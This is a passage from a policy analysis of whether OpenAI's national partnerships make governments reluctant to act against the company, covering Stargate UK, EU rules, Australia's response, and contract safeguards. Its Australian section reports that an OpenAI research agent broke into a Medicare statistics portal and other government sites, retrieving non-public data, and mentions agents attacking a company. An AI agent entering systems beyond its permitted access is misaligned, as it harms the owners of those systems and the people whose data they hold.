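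The pause might have discouraged ministers from imposing stricter rules, an effect that would be less visible. In December 2025 a government working group was considering whether to legally require developers to summarize their training data and disclose the programs that collect it from websites. By August 2026 the government was offering only to look at best practice, as part of a review of creators' control over their work, according to its reply to the petition *Protect creators' rights* (Phelan). Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee on communications, had objected in May that best practice would not make developers comply.

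However, the government had announced that review in March, before the pause. Ministers could have worried about losing investment even then, but they gave other reasons for not choosing an option, including thin evidence and differences between countries' laws, according to DLA Piper.

A change of ministers also helps explain the later delay. Burnham became prime minister in July and reshuffled the ministers responsible. He confirmed a new intellectual property minister only in late August, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). In October the chair of the Commons culture committee was still asking which minister was in charge, in a letter the House of Commons published as *AI and copyright* (2026).

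News Anyway reports that technology companies are still lobbying for an exception, so OpenAI may get one. If ministers approved one and OpenAI promptly restarted Stargate UK, the case that OpenAI had used the project as pressure would be much stronger.

### Was copyright a reason to pause?

Stargate UK was meant for running finished models, whereas the copyright dispute was mainly about training them, so copyright is a surprising but possible reason to stop the project. A company that put its models on British servers would take on some legal risk, because most large developers train abroad and British courts have not finally settled whether bringing such a model into the country infringes copyright. The High Court ruled for the developer on this point in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025, and the law firm Lewis Silkin does not expect the Court of Appeal's decision until 2027.

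Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to blame British regulation when Europe had similar copyright problems. His comparison is imperfect, because EU law already allows commercial training on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out, and Britain had just declined to adopt a similar rule. Still, Google, which also trains frontier models, reportedly agreed to rent capacity at an Nscale site in west London despite the same uncertainty.

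### Was it the electricity?

British industrial electricity costs about four times as much as American or Norwegian electricity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Nscale's Loughton plan allowed about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, so OpenAI's first 8,000 chips would have drawn about 17 megawatts. If electricity cost £200 per megawatt-hour in Britain and £50 in America or Norway, which matches the reported ratio, running those chips in Britain would cost an extra £23 million a year, and running 31,000 would cost an extra £88 million.

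The hardware for the first 8,000 chips would cost around £90 million a year over five years, based on the estimate Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave for a one-gigawatt site. So expensive electricity would have added noticeably to the bill, but a company determined to be in Britain could have paid it.

Getting a grid connection may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The Next Web reports a wait of three to eight years. In November 2026 Qatar's AI company, Qai, and the investor Brookfield agreed to put £2.5 billion into a data centre at the Drax power station in northern England, which already has a connection. EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026) reports that the first phase could open by early 2028. Investors were still willing to build in Britain if they could get power.

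### Spending cuts and Stargate Norway

OpenAI may have paused simply to save money. It had closed a $122 billion funding round in late March and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors scrutinize large, uncertain commitments. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of the British government's IT, told Computer Weekly that energy and copyright were real concerns but probably not the only reasons for the pause. He thought the coming share sale had made OpenAI more cautious, and suggested that the pause might also be a way to press for more government support.

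Norway is the best comparison because it has the cheap electricity that Britain lacks. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre with Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker at Kvandal, near Narvik. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* calls it the first OpenAI for Countries data centre in Europe. The partners aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, and OpenAI was to be the first customer.

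By June 2026, OpenAI was backing away from Norway too, according to Stanford HAI. Nscale also had Microsoft as a large customer there. Parameter's *Nvidia CEO invests 500m in UK startup Nscale* reports that Nscale and Aker had signed a five-year, $6.2 billion agreement with Microsoft for AI infrastructure, mainly in Norway. If the company building a host country's AI infrastructure has other customers, the country loses less when OpenAI withdraws, so it has less reason to offer OpenAI favours.

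ITPro also mentions reports that OpenAI and Oracle gave up an expansion of their main site in Abilene, Texas, in March 2026, amid financing concerns and changed capacity needs. Neither British copyright law nor British electricity prices can explain cuts in Texas or near Narvik. But The Next Web noted that most of OpenAI's American building continued, which made Britain look like an exception. OpenAI also kept its cheaper British commitments, including its work under the memorandum and a plan to make London its largest research centre outside the United States.

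OpenAI probably paused Stargate UK mainly to save money, and Britain's electricity costs made the project easy to cut. If so, OpenAI gave up nothing by also mentioning copyright. Doing so put some pressure on the government, whatever OpenAI intended, because ministers had just dropped the copyright exception that developers wanted. But OpenAI publicly asked for predictable rules and did not name a particular law as a condition for restarting.

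OpenAI has been more specific in Australia, where an executive said the company could not build a training centre under current copyright law. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* reports that the deputy prime minister denied this was an ultimatum.

### OpenAI and SAP in Germany

The German partnership gives OpenAI less chance to use investment as pressure, because OpenAI does not own the promised hardware. It could refuse to supply a model, but it could not cancel the 4,000 chips that SAP plans for its subsidiary Delos. If OpenAI withdrew, Delos could use the chips to run another developer's models.

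SAP has much more at stake in the German plan than OpenAI does, and more influence with the German government. It is one of Germany's most valuable companies and employs thousands of people in the country. If ministers softened a rule to protect the service, they would probably do so at SAP's request, and OpenAI would benefit without having to ask.

### Ordinary lobbying and American tariffs

AI firms can influence governments without a partnership. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption sent 40 information requests to 18 British public bodies about how data-centre policy was made. UA.News' *Уряд Британії провів 137 зустрічей із бізнесом щодо датацентрів*, citing the Guardian, reports that ministers and senior officials met 137 companies, two community groups and no environmental organisations between July 2024 and June 2026. Spotlight on Corruption also counted 38 ministers, senior officials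 and advisers who took jobs with companies working in AI, including nine from the technology department.

These figures suggest that business had far better access than its critics did, but they do not show that OpenAI's memorandum gave it more influence than a similar company without one. Showing that would require comparing how the same officials treated both companies on the same rule.

American trade policy exerts stronger pressure. Britain charges a 2% digital services tax on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how Starmer's government nearly cut the tax in exchange for lower tariffs. The Trump administration has threatened 100% tariffs over such taxes, and in August 2026 Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the British one. It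 has kept the tax so far and reportedly wants a global arrangement to replace it.

A country with no OpenAI partnership could face the same tariffs. But pressure from tariffs and pressure from investment are hard to separate in Britain, because the companies announced their £31 billion of investment alongside a technology pact between the two governments. Talks on the pact have since stalled over the tax and Britain's online safety rules. A minister who gave way on the tax might be trying to save the pact, the investments, or exports that have nothing to do with AI.

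### The EU's delay to its AI rules

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties fall mainly on companies that sell or use them. OpenAI's main duties come from separate rules on general-purpose models, which the postponement did not remove. SAP, which sells software for managing staff, had more to gain directly from the delay than OpenAI did.

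European companies asked for a delay well before they had a partnership with OpenAI to protect. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year pause. SAP also began lobbying before its deal with OpenAI. The American government wanted looser European rules as well. These efforts are enough to explain the delay without Stargate.

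A record showing that a government supported the delay to protect a deal with OpenAI would establish a link between the two. The public announcements of the British, Norwegian and German deals mention no requirement to weaken laws, but this is only weak evidence against a link, because a company would be unlikely to include such a demand in a press release.

The European Commission has not yet chosen a direction on copyright. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a consultation that closed on 3 November. Some options would be stricter for developers, such as independent audits, a central register of opt-outs and a duty to disclose the programs they use to collect data.

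### What Britain gave investors

The clearest favours to investors in Britain concerned land and electricity. In 2026 the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the local council's chief executive urging approval of Nscale's Loughton data centre. According to IBTimes UK, council officers referred to his letter when they approved it. Microsoft left the project a few months later. The minister used his position to help a particular project, though the council was applying existing planning law and might have approved it anyway.

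Burnham's government went further on 28 October with its Data Centre Covenant. Ministers will help "strategic" data centres get to the front of the queue for grid connections if they meet tests on energy costs, local benefits, the environment, jobs and security. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) notes that the government has not yet settled what counts as strategic. The covenant followed OpenAI's pause and Microsoft's exit, and it eases one of the main obstacles to building in Britain.

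The covenant is still poor evidence that OpenAI's pause worked. It is open to any qualifying developer, and most of its measures were already part of existing policy or planned reforms, according to BCLP's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026). It also calls for data centres to pay their fair share of energy costs, which does little about the high prices OpenAI complained of. In return, the government gets benefits including secure computing for the health service and orders for British suppliers.

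The evidence from Britain, Norway, Germany and the EU does not show any European government changing a rule to win or keep an OpenAI partnership. Britain came closest by offering faster access to electricity, with conditions attached. OpenAI had singled out the copyright rule, but the British government had moved away from the company's position on it before the pause and had not moved back by December.

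## Whether partner governments still act against the firm

A fair test of whether partnerships restrain governments requires comparing a government that has a deal and has clashed with the firm to a similar government that had a similar clash without a deal. The partner government must also have something to lose by acting. A minister risks very little by scolding a company in public, but may endanger an investment by fining the company or restricting its product.

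Australia comes closest to meeting these conditions. In June 2026, six months after OpenAI announced a large investment in the country, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website. No other partner government appears to have clashed as directly and publicly with the company.

### OpenAI for Australia

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Australia in December 2025. Its largest part was a memorandum with NextDC, an Australian data-centre company, for a A$7 billion campus in western Sydney. OpenAI also promised to train more than a million people in AI with large employers. The Australian government was not a party to the memorandum, so it had no contract to lose and no money in the campus. But it could lose a promised investment that ministers had welcomed, worth about a quarter of 1% of the country's annual output.

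By then the government had become less keen on regulating AI. In 2024 a Senate committee called for an AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk, and complained of the technology companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that year, but dropped them in its National AI Plan, published the same week as OpenAI's announcement.

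That timing fits the co-optation argument, but the government may instead have been following advice from the Productivity Commission, its advisory body on economic policy. In August 2025 the commission had urged ministers to pause the guardrails and look for gaps in existing law first. The government also used the plan to decide against developers' interests on copyright. In the safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, it ruled out a text and data mining exception that would have let developers train models on Australian works without permission.

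The government changed course again in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that it would try to legislate national standards for AI companies and data centres. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* calls this a major policy pivot. OpenAI did not tell Australia about the Medicare break-in until September, so the break-in cannot have prompted the decision to legislate.

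### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

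OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws, and nobody noticed it for a day and a half. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to a report reposted in Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

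Officials at first treated the break-in as a minor technical matter. Services Australia rated the impact as "low" on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Three days later, officials told the office of Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, that the breach had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. The Australian Computer Society's publication Information Age reconstructed the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Gallagher tabled in parliament on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request.

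Some of the messages concern publicity. One of Gallagher's staff wanted to know whether OpenAI itself would announce the breach. Garrett McDonald, the security chief at Services Australia, planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Agencies often keep a flaw quiet while they fix it, and the published messages contain no sign that McDonald wanted to protect OpenAI's investment. But for a few days the government shared the company's interest in secrecy, though it might have done so without a partnership.

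### The government's response

Albanese soon made the breach public, and by 24 September his government had begun a rapid review of its laws and arrangements for such incidents (The News International, *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack*, 2026). He also set up a task force to investigate. Within a week, the government had ordered departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said he had told Altman so.

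A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, his chief strategy officer, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to establish more facts first, and conceded that the delay was a mistake.

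Information Age reports that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not reported it. With or without a partnership, a government cannot penalize conduct it doesn't know about, so a legal duty to report incidents is valuable. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one, and Anthropic said the same at the hearing.

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalize companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report security incidents quickly. Companies would also have to publish their safety frameworks and maintain controls throughout a model's development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Ministers will consider making it a crime for a company to develop a model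 that causes harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The prime minister's promises were firmer than the review's recommendations. He said that reporting would be mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The review had only advised the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty. The government expects to give details of its standards by the end of 2026 and introduce the law in 2027, which leaves plenty of time to weaken it.

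OpenAI has paid no penalty in Australia. The federal police said in November that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they had not begun a criminal investigation. That same month, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on another company in July. California went further than Australia even though it is OpenAI's home state and has more jobs and tax revenue from the company to lose. The attorney general is separately elected and does not answer to officials who seek investment, and that independence may matter more than the size of the stake.

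### An easy case to act on

Almost any government would object if a foreign company's software broke into its health system. Staying silent would have hurt Albanese politically, because Medicare is popular in Australia and voters were already wary of AI. In an August poll by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

He also risked little by speaking up. Australia was unlikely to lose the investment by acting, because OpenAI had apologised and endorsed the main new duty. Most of the benefit went to Australians, so the government had no reason to leave it to others to act.

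Australia would find it harder to limit a firm's power abroad. Suppose OpenAI released a model that endangered other countries' networks but had little effect on Australia's, or used its position to shut out rivals in Asia. Acting would harm Australia diplomatically and commercially, and most of the benefit would go elsewhere. The Medicare case doesn't indicate what Australia would do in that situation.

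The planned law may even help the government attract investment. After the US midterm elections in November, which many saw as a verdict on data centres and AI regulation, Albanese said communities would not support AI companies that lacked "social licence". On this view, having a regulator makes people more willing to accept a data centre near their homes. The law may therefore serve both voters and investors, which makes it weaker evidence that Australia would give up an investment to restrain a firm.

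Australia kept seeking investment throughout the dispute. Its security agencies want OpenAI and Anthropic to train models locally because they think this would give the government "access and influence" over leading systems. Marles also said Australia had to engage with frontier developers to shape the technology. According to Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, another repost, the government hopes that local data centres would keep models available during a war or diplomatic rupture. American export rules would still apply to a closed model running in Sydney, so local data centres may not keep it available.

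The agencies could be right that local training would give Australia more influence over the firm, because a government that licenses a training site may be able to demand inspections that it could not demand of a site in Texas. But Australia would also gain a campus, jobs and tax revenue that it could lose if it acted against the firm, so it would have more reason not to use that influence.

Copyright is a better test of Australia's willingness to restrain AI firms than the Medicare breach, because OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that Australia would need to change its copyright law to attract local training. The government has refused to weaken the law for that purpose, although it has explored changes that would let developers train on Australian works if they paid at least some of the owners. This refusal may already have lost Australia investment. It is better evidence of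 independence than the rebuke to Altman, but it shows only that the government has kept a policy it adopted before the NextDC deal.

### The Finnish-Norwegian appeal

On 21 September 2026, two days before Albanese's review made headlines, Australia joined an international appeal for control of frontier AI. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised the appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text.

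The 22 signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed level of capability. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

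The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. At least eight of the countries had an arrangement with OpenAI, through the government or a local company: Australia, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The other twelve were Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye.

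The most surprising signatory is the United Arab Emirates, whose foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, signed four months after its ambassador assured Washington that it was not hedging. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the other Gulf states with large AI plans, were not among the first signatories. Britain, South Korea, Greece, Malta and Argentina were also absent, though all five had some form of partnership or proposed project with OpenAI.

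Governments had various reasons for not signing the declaration, so a missing signature was not necessarily a favour to OpenAI. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. France had not signed by 24 September either, and may have wanted to lead its own initiative. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, also did not sign.

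Partner governments were clearly free to sign, but signing committed them to little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and does not create an agency, a testing regime or a capability threshold. The signatories were in some ways asking for less than the companies were. The appeal does not call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, although Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for one.

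OpenAI itself joined a similar appeal in November, organised by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the appeal covers independent evaluation, incident reporting and ways of interrupting a model, but that the announcement gave no timetable or penalties. A firm may support such texts sincerely, but a government does not show that it can restrain a firm by signing a text the firm would sign too.

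The September appeal did involve some friction with Washington. Two days earlier, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Emirates need American approval for chips, so signing showed a little independence from the government they depend on most. They would show far more independence by supporting a verification agency once it had a budget and the right to inspect the campus in Abu Dhabi.

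Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the appeal for strict control of advanced AI distracts from enforcement. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He says a global agreement would take years, whereas the EU could use its existing law now. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the appeal seven weeks after the Commission gained new powers to enforce that law.

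### The EU's enforcement powers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine developers, demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce serious risks and restrict a model's sale. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against any developer under these rules, though it may have asked for information privately.

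Four months is also too short to judge. France took almost eight months to impose the first large fine under the EU's data protection law, on Google in January 2019. The Commission took longer under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It began applying that law to the largest platforms in August 2023 and first fined one, Elon Musk's X, in December 2025. If the Commission takes as long to enforce the AI Act, the first fine will come in late 2028.

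The EU already has a version of the rule that Australia is considering. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. It is less clear how this applies to an unreleased model, like the one in the Medicare case. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about unintended actions by its agents. If some of those organisations are in Europe, the Commission has an obvious opportunity to test the rule.

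Partnerships have limited influence on whether the European Commission fines OpenAI. Germany, Estonia and Greece have deals involving the company, but the Commission makes the decision and has no campus or school licence of its own to protect. Member governments can still lobby it, and it has to consider American tariffs. If the Commission does not fine OpenAI, fear of US retaliation will be at least as plausible an explanation as SAP's contract.

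Strict enforcement by the Commission could make up for cautious enforcement elsewhere if OpenAI applied the resulting changes worldwide. It would do little for other countries if OpenAI made a separate European version or kept its model out of Europe. The Commission could do even less about conduct that affects only other countries, such as a break-in at an Australian website.

### Canada, Italy and South Korea

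Canada is the closest comparison with Australia, because OpenAI had no data-centre deal in Canada and was still looking for sites there in September. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the account of a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff had considered alerting the police months before the attack, but the company decided against it.

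Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and said he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. OpenAI then promised to change its rules for referring users to the police. Australia and Canada both publicly rebuked the company and demanded explanations. OpenAI's Australian deal did not visibly soften Australia's response, though the harm in Canada was far worse and the dispute there was about a different duty.

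Italy acted forcefully against OpenAI before it had any partnership with the company. Its data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023, and fined it €15 million in December 2024 over its handling of personal data. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The conference of Italian university rectors has since joined OpenAI's education programme. The conference doesn't control the data protection authority, so the authority's later decisions could show whether a regulator outside the deal stays as strict as it was before.

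South Korea went ahead with a law that affects OpenAI after partnering with the company. Its science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI in October 2025, and the country's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The act imposes safety duties on very large models and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, but that relief also applies to Korean companies, which had lobbied for it. There is no sign that the memorandum was the reason.

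### The record so far

The table covers events up to early December 2026 in countries where a deal, a clash or a relevant rule allows some comparison. It includes the EU because the EU can act for several countries that have deals.

| Country | Deal with OpenAI | Clash or issue | Government's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | NextDC memorandum, December 2025; government not a party | Agent entered the Medicare portal | Rebuke, task force, hearing and plan for a regulator | Apology, but no penalty; law due in parliament in 2027 |
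| Australia | Same | Developers want looser copyright law | Ruled out an exception before the deal | Policy unchanged, with talks about payment |
| Britain | Memorandum and data-centre plan, 2025 | Developers want looser copyright law | Dropped its preferred exception | Law unchanged; OpenAI paused the data centre |
| Emirates | Campus and investment, May 2025 | No public clash | Signed the September appeal | No binding rule |
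| South Korea | Memorandum, October 2025 | No public clash over the AI Basic Act | Brought the act into force | No fines for at least a year |
| Canada | No data-centre deal | OpenAI did not alert police about a user | Summoned the company | OpenAI promised new referral rules |
| Italy | None at the time | Handling of personal data | Suspension in 2023 and fine in 2024 | OpenAI challenged the fine |
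| EU | None of its own; several member states have deals | No public case under the AI Act's model rules | Gained enforcement powers in August 2026 | No known fine |

The table contains no clear case of a partner government dropping an action against OpenAI to protect a deal, or of one fining the company or restricting its product after signing. Most of the partners' actions were statements, reviews or plans. Italy imposed the strongest penalty, but did so before it had a partnership.

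With so few cases, even a large effect could go unnoticed. Suppose governments without deals act in 80% of serious clashes and a deal cuts this to 50%. The chance that three governments all act would then be about one in two without deals and one in eight with them. Seeing three partners all act would therefore be mild evidence against an effect, and so far Australia is the only partner to have had a serious public clash of this kind.

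The partnerships are also young. OpenAI launched its programme in May 2025, and most partner governments have not yet moved important work onto its models or opened a campus with OpenAI as the tenant. If dependence and stakes make governments more cautious, the effect should be stronger in 2030 than in 2026. Australia's response in the first year of a deal is a poor guide to what it would do if 10,000 people worked at local AI sites.

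Governments that already like AI companies are more likely to sign with them, which could make the deals' effect look larger than it is. Australia dropped its guardrails in the week that OpenAI announced its investment, and Britain favoured a looser copyright law before it signed anything. The best remedy is to compare each government's conduct before and after its deal, but AI has changed so much since 2024 that a government might have become stricter anyway.

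Public clashes are also a biased sample, because a clash usually becomes public when a government decides to complain. If an agency quietly dropped an inquiry to protect a data centre, outsiders would probably never hear about it. Most of what outsiders know about the Australian government's first nine days comes from emails it tabled only because Senator Payman asked for them.

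## Contract terms and policies that keep a government free to act

A government that wants to stay free to act against an AI firm should prepare before it signs, while the firm still wants the deal. Contract clauses are the cheapest way to do this. Keeping a working alternative to the firm's model costs much more, but it still helps in situations where a contract cannot.

### Notice before a cut-off

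A notice clause obliges a developer to keep a service running for an agreed period after it decides to stop. Moving to another system costs as much as before, but the customer can do the work while the old one still runs. OpenAI proposed to give Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, whereas Anthropic's customers had none when the June order arrived. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to ask for notice and transition help wherever they can get them.

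A developer that expects to keep its customer loses little by agreeing to a notice period. It will probably want an exception for misuse. The ministry should read that exception closely, because if any breach of the usage policy counts as misuse, the developer can avoid the notice period whenever it likes.

No contract allows an American company to break export law, so the clause would not have helped in June. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate with Washington as well. They suggest published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access ends. They also want the technology packages that Washington promotes abroad to include enforceable guarantees of continued access. The assurance that India's Krishnan reported in June falls well short of such a guarantee.

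### Leaving a supplier under EU law

Since September 2025, the Data Act has given customers of "data processing services" in the EU a right to switch providers, so a ministry there doesn't have to bargain for every exit clause. Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) explains that the term covers rented servers, platforms and some software. It probably also covers an AI model that a ministry uses over the internet, although lawmakers had cloud computing in mind.

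The EU Data Act, published on EUR-Lex, sets out how customers can switch cloud providers. The contract cannot require the customer to give more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, and must help the customer and keep the service running until it is done. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider must justify a longer period, up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once, for as long as it thinks appropriate. After the move, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers cannot charge for the switch.

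The customer can take at least its inputs to the service, the outputs and the metadata, according to official explanatory notes reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A ministry that left OpenAI could therefore take its prompts, the model's answers and probably its logs. It could not take the model, and perhaps not a version that OpenAI had adapted for it, because providers can keep assets protected by intellectual property law.

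The Act leaves several gaps. It caps the notice a customer must give at two months, but its switching rules set no notice period for a provider that withdraws. Contracts can still run for a fixed term and charge a fee for leaving early, though Goodwin thinks a disproportionate fee may be open to challenge. Jurainfo, a Danish legal site, reports that the European Commission's expert group does not read the notice rule as a general right to cancel.

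Two exemptions in the Data Act are especially likely to affect governments. The ban on switching charges does not cover a service built mainly for one customer and not sold widely, and none of the switching rules cover a trial version supplied for testing. A ministry that orders a bespoke system or keeps extending a pilot may therefore lose protection that an ordinary customer has. The Commission has proposed amending the Act (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission*, 2025), so a ministry should check the current text before relying on it.

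The European Commission has drafted standard clauses for cloud contracts, and governments outside Europe can copy the wording. BCLP's *EU Data Act* (2025) describes the clauses as aimed particularly at smaller businesses. They are voluntary, and customers can use them separately or as a set, according to the page *standard contractual clauses (SCCs)* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

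### Other suppliers and published agreements

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, plus an open-weight fallback. Only the United States and China currently qualify, and few American allies would run a ministry on a Chinese company's servers. Most partners will therefore end up with two American suppliers, and only the open-weight model would protect them from the US government.

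A ministry with two suppliers has to test its work on both and may lose a discount for buying everything from one. The US government evidently thinks having more than one supplier is worth the extra work and expense. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that tells American national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

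An agreement should at least leave the government free to buy elsewhere. The text the UK government published of its memorandum with OpenAI states that it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", and Chile's grants no exclusivity. Such a clause is easy to obtain but does little by itself, because a ministry that may legally buy from a rival still has to pay to switch.

Publishing the agreement helps outsiders check the government. Rivals who know the price and renewal date can prepare a competing bid, and members of parliament can ask what the ministry offered in return. Developers may resist, since other governments would ask for the same discount. Publishing a vague text achieves less. City AM's *Labour's OpenAI deal lacks transparency* reports criticism of the British memorandum, which has no enforcement mechanism.

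A government can also rule out special treatment for the firm. Oil and mining companies have often obtained "stabilisation clauses", under which the host promises either not to change certain rules for them or to compensate them if it does. An AI agreement can prevent claims for such compensation by stating that it does not limit regulators' powers or future laws. An honest partner loses nothing by accepting this term, but it does not ease a minister's worry about losing a campus.

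### Separating the promoter from the regulator

Good contract terms reduce what a government could lose. Separate institutions can shield the people who decide whether to act from that loss, which is the second of the five steps. The Data Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to "neither seek nor take instructions for individual cases" from other public bodies or private parties. An education ministry worried about its ChatGPT licences could not lawfully order such an authority to drop a case against OpenAI.

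This independence covers only individual cases. Ministers usually still set the regulator's budget and propose new laws, so separation would not have changed who decided Britain's copyright policy. Separation can also leave the regulator poorly informed, because the ministry running the partnership is the one that sees how the model behaves every day. The government could require that ministry to pass on technical and incident reports but forbid it from commenting on whether the regulator should act.

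Rules on jobs after government address the risk that officials might go easy on a future employer. Britain normally bars former ministers from lobbying the government for two years. Rishi Sunak began advising Anthropic fifteen months after leaving office, so such a ban would cover only the first nine months of that job. A lobbying ban stops former ministers from exploiting their contacts, but serving officials can still favor a firm in the hope of a job there. Governments can do more to prevent this by taking officials off a firm's cases once they discuss employment with it, and by requiring a long break before they join the firm. Long breaks make it harder for governments to recruit from AI firms, where many of the people who understand the technology work.

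Limiting how much of a state fund can go into one AI developer would do more to keep a government free to act than limiting the share of the developer it can own. Norway's sovereign wealth fund cannot own more than 10% of a company's voting shares, which limits its control of the company but not the money at risk. GIC's stake in Anthropic, at roughly 1%, is far below that limit and was worth about $15 billion. If a $500 billion fund could put only 1% of its money into each developer, it could invest at most $5 billion in any of them. It would also have to give up gains like the $20 billion that MGX made on Anthropic. Such a cap is a low priority for a small country, because its fines would barely move a developer's share price and so would barely reduce the value of its fund's stake.

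### Running models at home

A government that keeps an open-weight model in case its AI supplier cuts off access should regularly practise switching to it, as Woodward and Rogoyski advise. It should also run the model on its own servers, because a foreign company hosting the model could withdraw that service too. For Kimi K3, one such model, the developer recommends at least 64 AI chips.

Smaller models can be good enough for a particular task. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that Apertus, though well below the frontier, translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

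CNAS, a Washington think tank, tracks such efforts in its Sovereign AI Index. The first edition, from April 2026, listed 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The updated edition, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists 184 projects, with data up to June. About 59% of them involve infrastructure, 32% models and 9% data. The ten biggest spenders account for roughly 90% of the disclosed money.

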